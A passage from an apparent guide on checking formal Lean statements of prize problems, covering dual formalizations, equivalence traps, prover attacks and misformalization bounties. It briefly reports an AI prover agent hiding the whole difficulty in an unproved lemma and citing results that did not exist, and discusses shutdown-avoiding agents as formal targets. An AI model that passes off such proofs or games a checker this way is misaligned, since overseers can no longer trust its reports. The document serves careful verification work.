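Someone who wrote neither draft then compares the files and tries to prove each statement from the other. Each difference goes back to the posers as a question about a concrete case, such as "Should an agent that halves the chance of a press be able to win?" The overseers also check with the posers where the drafts agree, because both formalizers may have made the same guess.

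The organiser should not settle differences between formalizations by majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but picking out the correct answer took someone who knew the law.

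### What the comparison can find

One statement is stronger than another if it implies the other, and strictly stronger if the other does not imply it. Either two drafts are equivalent, one is strictly stronger, or neither implies the other.

If a proof that the drafts are equivalent passes the checks described below, the organiser can announce whichever draft is easier to read. Publishing the other draft with the proof lets entrants work with either.

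If one draft is strictly stronger, the organiser looks for a case that satisfies only the weaker one and asks the posers whether that case should win. The stronger draft can be the wrong one to announce. The faulty draft of Green's question, for example, was stronger than the version he meant.

If neither draft implies the other, they usually differ in at least two ways. In the table above, an agent that halves the chance of a press but stops along with everything it has built satisfies B's definition but not A's. An agent that leaves the button alone but has built a helper that keeps working satisfies A's but not B's. The organiser should ask the posers about each term separately, because they may want A's meaning of "prevent" and B's meaning of "shut down", which would make both drafts wrong.

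If nobody can find either a proof that the drafts are equivalent or a case where they differ, the comparison is unfinished, and the organiser shouldn't count it as agreement.

### The equivalence trap

In logic, an implication holds whenever its conclusion is true, so any two statements that Lean can prove are equivalent. *SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "5 is prime" and "√2 is irrational". To derive the second from the first, a prover can ignore the first and cite Mathlib's proof that √2 is irrational. Any two statements that Lean can disprove are also equivalent.

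The odd covering problem shows how this could mislead an organiser. Suppose formalizer A omits "greater than 1" and formalizer B omits "distinct". As shown earlier, either omission makes the statement trivially true, so Lean will accept a proof that the two drafts are equivalent, even though they contain different errors and neither states Erdős and Selfridge's problem. An organiser who took that proof as confirmation that the drafts were correct would announce a prize that anyone could win in minutes.

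If a proof of "A implies B" never uses A, it is a proof of B alone. When A and B are both sound versions of an open problem, nobody can write such a proof without solving the problem, so finding one is a warning that a version may be flawed. *Beyond Compilation* accepts an equivalence certificate only if the proof in each direction uses its assumption. A proof can cite an assumption it doesn't need, so one of Li and colleagues' programs also withholds the assumption and checks whether the proof still goes through.

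A genuine equivalence proof doesn't settle either statement. Both stay open, and the prize can go ahead.

To show that two drafts mean the same thing, the organiser should compare their definitions before their full theorems. For the covering problem, this means proving that any finite collection of residue classes meets A's conditions exactly when it meets B's. The claim fails for 0 mod 1, which A allows and B doesn't, so comparing the definitions reveals an error that the equivalence proof did not. For a shutdown problem, the claim would cover every agent in every environment the model can describe.

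Comparing two formalizations is harder when they use different mathematical objects. One might describe an agent as a table of probabilities and the other as a function from past observations to actions. Someone then has to define a translation between the two and prove that it preserves everything that matters. *FormaTheoria* (2026), a project that turns mathematical literature into Lean, lists two similar obstacles. Sources may give equivalent definitions that Lean does not treat as equal, or use one name for different objects.

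*Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) describes a program that compares two files piece by piece. It looks for a counterpart to every definition in the reference file, and accepts two definitions if they become identical once Lean has worked them out in full. This suits formalizers who fill in a common outline, but their drafts are less independent because whoever wrote the outline has already decided what the pieces are.

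Even Lean's own equality test can report a false match. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) gives an example in which the reference statement is about a particular polynomial and another version replaces that polynomial with `wilsons_poly`, an undefined name. Lean treated the name as a variable, filled it in with the polynomial from the reference, and reported a match. Turning off auto-implicit, as the checklist for syntactic errors recommends, should prevent this.

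### Error rates of automatic checkers

*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) introduced BEq+, a program that tries to prove each of two Lean statements from the other using a fixed set of methods. Li and colleagues ran it on 1,303 pairs of statements. They found that 95.8 percent of the pairs it accepted were equivalent, but that it accepted only 61.8 percent of the equivalent pairs.

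Their own program, SemantEq-Eval, allows only steps that should preserve the subject of a statement. It can rearrange the logic, rewrite a phrase using an equation or equivalence in the library, change variables, or weaken a claim. To accept two statements as equivalent, it must find a chain of such steps in each direction. On those 1,303 pairs, it wrongly accepted none and found 65.6 percent of the equivalent ones. On 100 non-equivalent pairs chosen as a hard test, including all ten that BEq+ had already misjudged, BEq+ accepted 54 and SemantEq-Eval accepted none.

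A stronger prover is more likely to prove that two formal statements imply each other even when they should not count as equivalent. Li and colleagues asked GPT 5.6 Sol to prove both directions for 104 pairs they had judged non-equivalent. It succeeded for 43 pairs under one of their four prompts and 45 under another. A second program, which audits finished proofs, rejected all 104 pairs and certified up to 330 of 407 equivalent ones. The way the pairs were labelled partly explains why it rejected all 104, because 88 of them had come up for relabelling after the programs failed to certify them in both directions. A person made the final decision on each label.

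These programs often miss real equivalences, so a rejection doesn't show that two drafts differ. It may still show which draft is at least as strong. For up to 70 of the 104 non-equivalent pairs, the audit certified that one statement implies the other. An organiser has only one problem to check, so it is practical to have someone read the rejected proofs.

A language model's verdict is less dependable. *Beyond Compilation* examined ten pairs in which GPT-5.2 had accepted one formalization and rejected the other. Lean proved nine of the pairs equivalent. In one pair, the two statements were identical, but GPT-5.2 had graded them 10 and 2. In *Autoformalizer with Tool Feedback* (2025), an older model, QwQ-32B, approved 8.3 percent of slightly altered, incorrect statements and rejected 32.4 percent of correct ones.

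Li and colleagues designed their method to compare a draft with a trusted reference, and they warn that a draft that repeats a mistake in the reference will pass. Neither of two independent drafts is a trusted reference, so agreement between them is good evidence only if the formalizers were unlikely to make the same mistake.

### Does a second formalizer multiply the safety?

Suppose each formalizer has a 15 percent chance of misformalizing the problem, close to the rate of at least 14 percent found in the audit of the Formal Conjectures library. If their errors are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.15 × 0.15, or 2.25 percent. Comparing the drafts should still catch most of these cases, because two wrong drafts will usually contain different errors. If there are ten equally likely errors, the chance that both formalizers make the same one is 0.225 percent, about 1 in 440.

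This calculation leaves out shared causes of error. Of the 291 corrections reported in *Formal Conjectures*, 252 fixed translation errors, which a second formalizer can help catch. The other 39 fixed errors that came from wrong or incomplete informal text, and two formalizers may both copy the same flaw.

If 39 in 291 errors come from the text, they account for about 2.0 of the 15 percentage points, and the other 13 points are translation errors. The chance that both formalizers make the same translation error is about 0.17 percent. If both always copy the errors in the text, the total risk of a shared error is about 2.2 percent, ten times the figure for independent errors. A third formalizer working from the same text would only reduce the risk to about 2.0 percent.

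Formalizers won't always copy the flaws in the informal text. When the text only leaves something out, as in 23 of the 39 cases, one formalizer may fill the gap while the other doesn't, and comparing their versions will reveal it. If they share only the errors from the other 16 cases, where the text was wrong, the risk is about 1 percent. The risk could be much higher for alignment. If half of all errors came from the informal text and both formalizers copied them, comparing their versions would reduce a 15 percent risk only to about 7.6 percent.

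Erdős problem 918 has a flaw of this kind. It asks for a very large graph in which every subgraph of a certain smaller, still infinite, size needs exactly ℵ₀ colours, where ℵ₀ is the smallest infinity. But removing all the links from such a subgraph leaves one that needs only one colour, so no graph qualifies. A 1968 paper by Erdős and András Hajnal has "at most ℵ₀" and considers only induced subgraphs, which keep all the links between their points. A 1969 paper by Erdős omits both "at most" and the restriction to induced subgraphs. Two careful formalizers working from the 1969 wording could write the same impossible condition and prove their drafts equivalent.

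Asking formalizers to report suspicious text should help, but an organiser can't depend on an AI system to do it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) argues that no AI formalizer can determine when it must not translate.

### Evidence from independent programs

N-version programming also relies on errors being independent. Several people write a program to the same specification, all the versions run together, and the system uses the majority output. If the versions fail independently, they should very rarely fail together.

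Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random tests. Six versions never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99 percent of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, while the test statistic in the paper implies that independent failures would have produced about 126 such tests. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

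About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds numbers. More than one programmer checked only one of the two angles (0 and 180 degrees) at which three points lie on a straight line. A formalizer could make a similar mistake at a boundary value. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because they had revised it after problems in an earlier experiment.

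Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says the experiment tested one aspect of the method, the statistical independence of failures. The original paper had said that the result might not extend to other programs and did not mean that the method never works.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. Forty-eight versions passed the entry test. Two or more of them failed together on 429 of a million inputs, while about 115 such inputs would be expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty versions used the circle through three points where the task required the smallest circle containing them. Another fault came from an ambiguity about angles in the specification, which Knight and Leveson had considered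 free of such problems.

Redundancy still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote among three. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit on 224 programming problems. Combining five versions raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

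No published experiment appears to have measured how often independent formalizers make the same error in a Lean statement. Maji's study is closer to this task than the programming experiments are, but it measures agreement rather than correctness. Its strongest pair of models agreed on only 34.4 percent of documents and contradicted each other on 42.7 percent. Some of the disagreement may be due to the instructions, because one model had to translate literally and the other had to infer clinical intent.

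Evidence from other tasks suggests that language models often share errors. In the test on Colombian law, when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, so some of those matches happen by chance. If two formalizers who were both wrong made the same error 87 percent of the time, the risk of a shared error would be about 2 percent instead of 0.225 percent, even with a perfect informal text.

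### Choosing different formalizers, and the cost

Comparing formalizations from different AI models is better than comparing several from one model. Nogueira and colleagues found that versions from a single model achieved less than 30 percent of the possible gain, and that the choice of model mattered more than the programming language or the prompt. Rewording the problem seems to add little. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (2026) gave seven models paraphrased theorems and found that their outputs differed mostly because some code didn't compile, rather than because the meanings differed.

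Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to have more correlated errors. Two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), a study of mathematics tutoring, three models agreed with each other more than any of them agreed with the human consensus. At least one formalizer should therefore be a person, preferably one who knows the alignment literature and did not learn the problem from the people who posed it.

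The organiser can also ask one formalizer to use Mathlib's definitions wherever possible and another to write the main ones from scratch. This would probably have exposed the unsuitable definition of a partition that a draft of Erdős problem 274 borrowed from Mathlib. It also makes the two versions harder to prove equivalent, since someone has to connect the new definitions to Mathlib's.

Using a different proof assistant is less certain to help. Isabelle and Lean both define division by zero as 0, so switching from one to the other would not remove that trap. Knight and Leveson mention an experiment in which one person wrote specifications in three languages, and they call its independence "syntactic only". In Ron and colleagues' data, 81 of the 146 pairs of failing programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs. Someone must also translate one of the statements before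 Lean can compare them. *ITPEval* (2026), a benchmark for such translations, warns that a translated statement can pass Lean's type check while expressing a weaker or different theorem.

Writing extra drafts used to be the main expense. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), N independent versions of a program cost about N times as much as one, but language models have made each version much cheaper. For a prize statement, the main expense is now likely to be comparing the drafts and using the posers' time. If 15 percent of drafts are wrong, about 28 percent of pairs contain at least one wrong draft, and other pairs will differ in harmless ways that someone still has to examine.

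Two human formalizers and a few drafts from different AI models seem a reasonable start for an alignment prize, though nobody has tested that number. If there is money for another formalizer, that person should work from a different source, such as the posers' original paper or a recorded interview with them, because another draft from the same text can't reveal a flaw that everyone has copied from it.

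## Trying to break the statement with automated provers

Two formalizers may agree because they made the same mistake, so the organiser also has strong AI provers try to win the prize before anyone outside the project sees the statement. A prover looks for any proof that Lean will accept, even one that has little to do with what the posers meant. If the statement allows a shortcut, a prover may well find it.

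Each prover should have four targets:

| Target | What a quick success suggests | Earlier error of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Prove the statement | A missing requirement | Covering systems that allow the modulus 1 |
| Prove its negation | A missing assumption or a bad boundary value | Green's question stated for N = 1 |
| Disprove special cases known to be true | A wrong definition | Polynomials with infinitely many odd coefficients |
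| Prove that the assumptions contradict each other | A statement from which anything follows | The pattern for which 0 counted as a period |

Failing to find a contradiction is only weak evidence that the assumptions are consistent. A witness, meaning an example that satisfies all the assumptions, proves that they are, so the organiser should use the provers to look for one if the test set doesn't already include it.

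If a prize requires an agent with certain properties, the negation is that no such agent exists. A prover trying to prove the negation could rediscover an impossibility result, such as Thornley's first theorem, before the sponsor announces the prize.

### The loop in the Formal Conjectures library

The Formal Conjectures maintainers already run AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system trained to write Lean proofs, on submissions before merging them. AlphaProof and similar systems also regularly attempt proofs and disproofs across the whole library. Inspecting the results by hand "primarily reveals misformalizations", according to *Formal Conjectures*. The maintainers then correct the statements, and the provers can try again.

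Erdős problem 918 shows what a prover can add to human review. The 1969 wording was impossible to satisfy, and AlphaProof found that an apparent fix, restricting it to induced subgraphs, also had a trivial solution. The revised wording still required every induced subgraph on ℵ₁ points to need exactly ℵ₀ colours. If ℵ₀ colours are enough for ℵ₁ points, at least one colour must appear on ℵ₁ of them. Those points have no links between them, so they form an induced subgraph on ℵ₁ points that needs only one colour. The maintainers changed "exactly ℵ₀" to "at most ℵ₀".

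AlphaProof also misses errors. The audit of 100 statements found four that were unprovable. Unprovable statements are usually false and can therefore be disproved, but AlphaProof disproved none in 20 runs through all 100, ten of which used 16 times as much search as the others. AlphaProof is a small model, and a stronger one might have done better.

### The AlphaProof Nexus run

The largest published run of this kind on open problems used AlphaProof Nexus, an agent that combines AlphaProof with Google's language model Gemini. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) ran it on all 353 Erdős statements then in the Formal Conjectures library. They stopped each search after 3,000 episodes, each a working session on a draft proof. The agent resolved nine statements for a few hundred dollars each, and after each success experts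 checked whether the Lean text matched the original conjecture.

Those nine statements belong to seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the problems (26, 125, 152 and 846) as unambiguously resolved. Problem 12 has three parts, and the agent settled two. Problem 741 depended on the meaning of "density". For problem 138, which concerns the van der Waerden numbers W(k), the agent proved only a variant that Erdős had also posed, that the gap between W(k) and W(k+1) grows without limit. The main question, whether W(k) grows faster than any exponential, was still open. A sponsor who had put the variant in the prize file by mistake would have paid for a proof that didn't answer the main question.

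The agent resolved problem 125 in two rounds. Erdős and his co-authors had asked about two sets, the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 and the numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. They wanted to know whether the sums of one number from each set have positive density. The agent first found a proof for exact density, which exposed the ambiguity in the word "density". After the wording changed to "lower density", the agent proved that the lower density is zero, which resolved that version too. An organiser who had corrected the wording without running the agent again would have announced a prize that the agent could win.

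In another case, only the person who posed the problem could tell whether the agent had solved the intended version. Problem 57 on Ben Green's list is whether two families of functions are the same. The agent solved it for real-valued functions, but Green said he had meant complex-valued ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues then used numerical searches to find a candidate counterexample to the intended version, and the agent proved that it worked.

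### Reading a success

Sponsors normally offer prizes only for problems that experts have failed to solve. If an automated prover settles the formal version in an afternoon, it is more likely that the formal statement contains a mistake than that the prover has solved the intended problem. In *OEIS Open*, Adamczewski (2026) also expects misformalized conjectures to be easier to resolve than sound ones.

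But some quick successes do resolve the intended problem. GPT-6 Astra disproved Erdős problem 74 in all six attempts, once for $47, and Adamczewski and Bloom present this as a genuine answer to a question that Erdős and two colleagues asked. Human reviewers also found no misformalizations among 44 conjectures about integer sequences that AlphaProof Nexus proved. Those statements were simple, and most had probably received little attention, so an easy proof was less surprising than it would be for a prize problem.

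A result may also be in the literature already. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Erdős problem 397, which AI was credited with solving, had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In one set of 100 open conjectures from the Formal Conjectures library, 17 have since moved to the solved list, three of them because someone found that the answer had already been published.

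Someone who knows the problem therefore has to read every proof or disproof that a prover finds. The quickest clue is often what the proof exploits. A counterexample at N = 1 suggests that someone forgot a condition. But when a model disproved a 2013 conjecture by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun, its counterexample was n = 550,172, which is unlikely to be a forgotten boundary case. The reader should also check which assumptions the proof uses. If a proof about shutdown never uses the assumption that people can press the button, the statement may not be about shutdown.

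The provers should keep running after the first success, because a statement can have more than one defect. Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among the six disproofs of problem 74. If different proofs rely on different gaps in a draft, the organiser can fix all the gaps before the next round.

### What a failed attack shows

FrontierMath Erdős is the best public evidence of what provers fail to do. In the official run, each of five models had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved problem 1 during that run, but it spent $405, so the result didn't count towards its score. An organiser with a $300 limit would have recorded that statement as having survived.

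Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets. These raised the number of resolved conjectures to five and the total cost to more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. Astra resolved two of the five, problems 548 and 571, in only one of three attempts each. A prover with a one in three chance of success per attempt will fail three times in a row about 30 percent of the time. Eight attempts would reduce that to 4 percent if they were independent, but attempts by one model probably aren't.

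If automated provers fail to prove a statement, it is less likely to have an easy shortcut but no less likely to be too strong to be true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 percent of drafts have a shortcut, 10 percent are false, and the rest are sound but too hard for any prover. If the provers find 80 percent of the shortcuts but fail to prove this draft, the chance that it has one falls from 10 to about 2 percent. The chance that it is false rises slightly, to 11 percent, because the provers cannot prove a false statement. If they also try to prove the negation, and can do so for half of the false drafts, the chance that a draft is false after both attempts fail is about 6 percent. Neither attempt can detect a statement that is independent of Lean's axioms.

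A prover can fail for reasons unrelated to the statement. A prover called *h1* (2026) made 16 attempts at problem 125, which AlphaProof Nexus had already resolved, and all of them hit Lean's time limits. An organiser should record why each attempt ended and should not count crashes or timeouts as evidence that the statement is sound.

Partial proofs from failed runs can also mislead. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that their agent often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem. It also relied on supposedly known results that did not exist. The transcripts are still worth searching for remarks that a case is trivial or that an assumption looks wrong.

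A failed attack also becomes outdated quickly. Astra resolved five conjectures and failed on 56 others, despite making between two and five complete attempts at each, 172 in all. By October 29, 2026, 17 conjectures had been solved, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI that month, according to the page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Astra had resolved only five of the 17, and at least five of the other 12 must have been among the 56 it failed on. These were hard problems with carefully chosen statements, so the new proofs don't point to defects. But an organiser who had used Astra's failures to predict how long a prize would go unclaimed would have been wrong within weeks.

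### A protocol for the runs

**Models.** The organiser should use at least two of the strongest general models, from different companies, and let them run Lean and read its error messages. In *Formal Conjectures*, one version of GPT-5.6 proved 26.5 percent of the audited set without tools and 62 percent with them. An elaborate agent is less important. Adamczewski gave Claude Opus 4.8 a few basic tools and $50 per conjecture, and it resolved 147 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. The more elaborate AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 44 of them at a similar cost per success, though it used an older language model. Small models are a poor substitute, since the two that Tsoukalas and colleagues tried solved none of the nine Erdős statements.

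Some attempts should include an instruction to look for mistakes in the statement. Otherwise, a model that recognises a famous problem may go straight to the hard mathematics and miss them.

**Budget.** Cheap attempts should come first, because they should be enough to find simple defects. Adamczewski found that spending ten times as much on the integer sequences raised the share of conjectures resolved by only about ten percentage points. An organiser could spend up to $50 per attempt on early drafts and $300 or more on the final text. For a $100,000 prize, two models could each make four attempts on each of the four targets, which would cost at most $9,600 with each attempt capped at $300. For a $5,000 prize, each model could make one attempt on each target, which would cost at most $400 with a $50 cap.

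These amounts are suggestions, and no one appears to have tested them. Larger prizes justify spending more because entrants will spend more too. Someone with a one in ten chance of winning $1 million could reasonably spend almost $100,000 on the attempt, and might have access to a model that the organiser can't yet buy.

Whoever reads the proof should be able to explain in a few sentences why the prover could settle the statement, and the posers should agree with the explanation. For a defect such as N = 1, this may take minutes. If a day's reading reveals no defect, the organiser should search the literature, ask a specialist to study the proof, and delay the announcement until both are done. Adamczewski and Bloom published only provisional explanations of their five results and said that experts had not yet properly "digested" the proofs. If the solution is real, the sponsor has the answer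 for the cost of the run and no longer needs that prize.

A leaked draft gives some entrants a head start, and a leaked exploit could win someone the whole prize. Adamczewski and Bloom ran their agents in containers without network access, which stops an agent from posting the problem or looking up the answer. The company that provides the model can still see the text, so the organiser should get written terms on who can see the prompts, how long the company keeps them and whether it trains on them. If that company might enter the competition, a model running on the organiser's own computers is safer, though it may be weaker. The people who run the attacks should be ineligible for the prize, like the posers who approve the statement.

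The organiser should rerun the provers after every change to the statement or its definitions, as problem 125 showed. A Mathlib update also calls for a rerun, because *Formal Conjectures* warns that updates can change what a statement means and that new library theorems can make a problem easier. The organiser should run the provers again when a clearly stronger model comes out, and once more in the last week or two before the announcement.

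## Paying outsiders to find misformalizations

Once the organiser's own team has run out of ways to test the statement, a misformalization bounty brings in outsiders who may find flaws the team missed. The organiser publishes the draft before the prize opens and pays anyone who can show that it differs from the intended problem.

No organiser appears to have offered a bounty specifically for misformalized statements. The closest idea comes from a workshop at Devcon 5, a conference on the Ethereum blockchain. Livnev and Lundfall's *Formally verified EVM golf and reverse bug bounties* announced two challenges about smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. In the first, the winner would be the contract that provably met a formal specification and cost the least to run. In the second, the "reverse bug bounty", participants had to write a faulty contract that still met the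 specification. The workshop description mentions no payout. The Manifund proposal on formalizing AI safety research lists a bounty programme for Lean challenges, but only as a speculative idea.

In the nearest paid precedent, the company Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety offered rewards for finding serious errors in Humanity's Last Exam, their collection of very hard questions for testing AI systems. The offer ran until March 21, 2025. Its terms, and those of contests that pay people to find flaws in blockchain software, are a useful starting point for a prize organiser.

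### Rules for the bounty

The organiser publishes the exact Lean file, its helper definitions and the software versions. Outsiders also need the posers' statement of intent, the list of formalization choices and the test cases with their agreed verdicts, because they can't show that a file differs from an intention they haven't seen. The organiser also lists the known defects, since reporting those will not earn a reward.

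Three kinds of defect should qualify:

| Defect | What the finder sends |
|---|---|
| An unintended solution | A proof of the statement that the checker accepts, and an explanation of why it doesn't answer the informal problem |
| A statement nobody can satisfy | A Lean proof of the negation, or of a contradiction between the assumptions |
| A reading the posers reject | A concrete case, a Lean proof of how the statement classifies it, and the passage in the statement of intent that requires the opposite verdict |

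For the agent with an off button, a finder could prove in Lean that an agent with a disobedient helper meets all three conditions, and then point to the sentence where the posers say that a button press must stop the work.

Software contests normally require working evidence of a flaw. In 2025 the Ethereum Foundation ran a contest to find flaws in Fusaka, an upgrade to the Ethereum blockchain. The rules in *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition* required every submission to include a proof of concept, a demonstration that the flaw was real. Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety went further and excluded issues that were "theoretical or highly speculative". An organiser should not copy that exclusion, because every defect in a theorem statement is theoretical.

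A proof submitted as an exploit may be an intended solution, and a disproof may correctly answer the informal problem. The rules should guarantee the main prize in either case, if it covers that kind of answer. Otherwise someone with a real solution would hold it back until the prize opened.

The checker determines whether the Lean evidence is valid, and the posers decide whether it conflicts with what they meant, preferably without knowing who sent it. Someone with no stake in the prize should settle disputes. In the Fusaka contest, the Ethereum Foundation made the final decision, and Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety reserved the right to deny or revoke any reward without notice. Such terms are simple to administer, but finders must trust the party that saves money by rejecting their reports.

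Scale AI rewarded duplicate reports on a first-come, first-served basis. The Ethereum Foundation counted duplicates as long as they arrived before the fix became public. For a prize statement, two reports should count as the same defect if the smallest correction that blocks one also blocks the other. In the draft covering problem, one report might submit the system 0 mod 1, and another the system 0 mod 1 and 0 mod 3. These are duplicates because both rely on the missing requirement that moduli be greater than 1. The system 0 mod 3, 1 mod 3 and 2 mod 3 relies on the missing requirement that moduli be distinct, so it earns a separate reward.

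The first person to report a defect could receive the full amount, and later reporters a few hundred dollars each if they report it before the organiser publishes it. Duplicate reports are worth paying for because they show how easy the defect was to find. The total for duplicates needs a cap, because a finder could pass the exploit to friends. Everyone who worked on the drafts should be ineligible, or a formalizer could leave an error in the file for a friend to report.

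Four weeks is a reasonable first window for reports. The Fusaka contest lasted 28 days and doubled the weight of valid reports from the first week. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016) covers 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws. Discoveries usually peaked within weeks of a launch, then fell roughly in proportion to t^−0.4, where t is the time since launch. On that curve, the rate in week 16 is still a third of the rate in week 1. A four-week window would therefore miss some late discoveries, although a single Lean file has far fewer places where defects could occur than a large website.

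During the Fusaka contest, developers fixed flaws in public, and the corrected code immediately replaced the old version. A prize organiser should move more slowly. After each fix, the organiser should repeat the earlier checks, publish the new text with an explanation of the defect, and allow at least two more weeks. Maillart and colleagues suggest advertising major changes and temporarily raising rewards to draw people back.

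Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety disqualified anyone who posted errors publicly, and software companies have good reason to keep flaws secret until they fix them. Secrecy is unnecessary for a prize that hasn't opened, because nobody can claim it yet. The organiser can publish a defect as soon as the posers confirm it, which also prevents anyone who was saving the same exploit from using it later.

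### Whether to report or wait

Someone who finds an unintended solution during the bounty can report it for a reward b. They can also stay quiet, wait for the prize to open and try to claim the main prize P. If the chance that this works is q, waiting is worth qP on average, so reporting pays at least as well when

b ≥ qP.

With P = $1,000,000 and q = 5 percent, the bounty must be at least $50,000.

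Three things have to go right for someone who waits. Nobody else may report the defect before the announcement, the finder must then be the first to claim the prize, and the organiser must pay. Suppose the finder puts the first chance at 40 percent and the second at 50 percent. The result then depends on what the finder believes about payment:

| What the finder believes | q | Smallest bounty |
|---|---|---|
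| The organiser pays for any proof the checker accepts | 20% | $200,000 |
| The rules exclude exploits, but the organiser would pay one time in four | 5% | $50,000 |
| The rules exclude exploits, and the organiser would pay one time in fifty | 0.4% | $4,000 |

A rule that exploiting a defect never earns the main prize can therefore save the sponsor a lot of money, but only if finders expect the organiser to apply it. They may doubt this, even though the organiser keeps $1 million by refusing to pay. The checker will already have accepted the proof, and the claimant can argue in public or in court that the organiser had promised to let the checker decide. The organiser might pay to end the argument. A claimant might also hide a two-line exploit in pages of irrelevant mathematics and present it as a real solution.

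The organiser can make the rule more believable by publishing it with the bounty, naming the person who will settle disputes, and giving examples of exploits that would not win. The rule may also make honest entrants fear that the organiser will call any surprising solution an exploit, so the organiser should have to show that the solution conflicts with the signed statement of intent.

Finders must also believe they will be paid. If they expect the organiser to reject half the valid reports, an advertised $50,000 is worth only $25,000 to them, and the organiser would have to advertise $100,000 to offer them $50,000 in expected value. Depositing the bounty money with a third party would help. Reporting a defect should not disqualify anyone from the main prize, since people who hope to solve the real problem are likely to be among the most careful readers of the draft.

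Competition makes it riskier to delay reporting a flaw. Sherlock (2025), a company that hosts contests to find flaws in smart contracts, says that more than 400 researchers take part in each contest and that flaws found by only one person are quite rare. A prize statement will probably attract fewer people, but some of them will use the same AI provers. HackenProof's *Bug bounty program* requires researchers to report a flaw within 24 hours of finding it, but this is hard to enforce because the organiser can't see when someone found it.

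The formula gives a minimum, and the reward also has to make the search worthwhile. A person who values their time at $100 an hour, spends 40 hours on the file and has a one in ten chance of finding a defect needs a $40,000 reward to break even. A $4,000 bounty might persuade someone to report an exploit they already had, but it would not justify that search.

Someone who finds that the statement is impossible to satisfy gains nothing by waiting to report it, unless the prize also pays for disproofs. If it doesn't, the organiser can set the reward based only on the cost of the search. The reward should still be substantial, because a prize no one can win wastes the time of everyone who enters.

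*Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), an economic model of software bounties, recommends basing rewards for severe flaws partly on what an exploit would be worth to an attacker. For a prize, that value is qP. In the model, the best reward falls as testing makes severe flaws less likely. The reward shouldn't fall below qP, though, because the flaw's unlikelihood makes no difference to someone who already holds an exploit. Public recognition can replace some of the cash. In the model, each extra dollar's worth of recognition lowers the best reward for a severe flaw by 50 cents. The computer scientist Donald Knuth, for example, has paid $2.56 to the first person to report each error in his books, and many recipients have kept the cheque as a trophy.

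### What earlier bounties and contests found

The Fusaka contest shows how much outsiders can find after an internal review. Sherlock's *The Ethereum Fusaka Audit Contest* (2025) describes a pot of up to $2 million, with the amount set by the most serious valid finding. A low-severity flaw would release $50,000, a medium one $200,000, a high one $500,000 and a critical one the full amount. More than 510 people took part, according to Sherlock, which hosted the contest and had an interest in presenting it as a success. They found four high-severity flaws, two medium, eight low and none critical, and submitted 85 minor observations. These findings released $500,000 of the Ethereum Foundation's possible $2 million.

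A misformalization bounty could copy this arrangement but pay a fixed amount for each exploitable defect instead of splitting a pot among the finders. Each person's share of a pot depends on what the others find, so nobody can compare it with qP in advance.

Higher rewards seem to bring in more serious flaws. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied a Google programme that raised its top reward from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. In the following six months, reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.50 to 4.67 a month. Flaws of high or critical severity rose from 9.88 to 15.33 a month, and the average payment for one rose from about $2,300 to $7,600. These figures imply that Google's monthly spending on serious flaws rose from about $23,000 to $116,000, a fivefold increase for 55 percent more flaws. Two other Google programmes that kept their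 old rewards had no significant increase, although other causes could explain part of the change.

The number of newcomers to the programme stayed about the same, but the higher rewards attracted a few very productive researchers and led existing participants to look for more valuable flaws. Maillart and colleagues found that each researcher discovers a limited number of flaws in any one programme, and that programmes with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many discoveries. An organiser should therefore spend part of the budget on reaching new people, including some who know the alignment literature.

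Money may not attract everyone who can read Lean. When Khoriaty (2024) asked Lean users in *Is there a bounty system?* about payments for proofs, Andrew Yang replied that he didn't think most people were there for money. The organiser could pay a few reviewers a flat fee to examine the draft, while leaving the bounty open to everyone else.

Several bounties have had exact mathematical targets, but they paid for solutions, not for finding errors in the problem statement. In 2021, the Ethereum Foundation fixed the parameters for attacks on several hash functions, which are basic components of cryptography. It set aside $200,000 for these *ZK Hash Function Cryptanalysis Bounties* and gave researchers about a year. The first successful attack would win.

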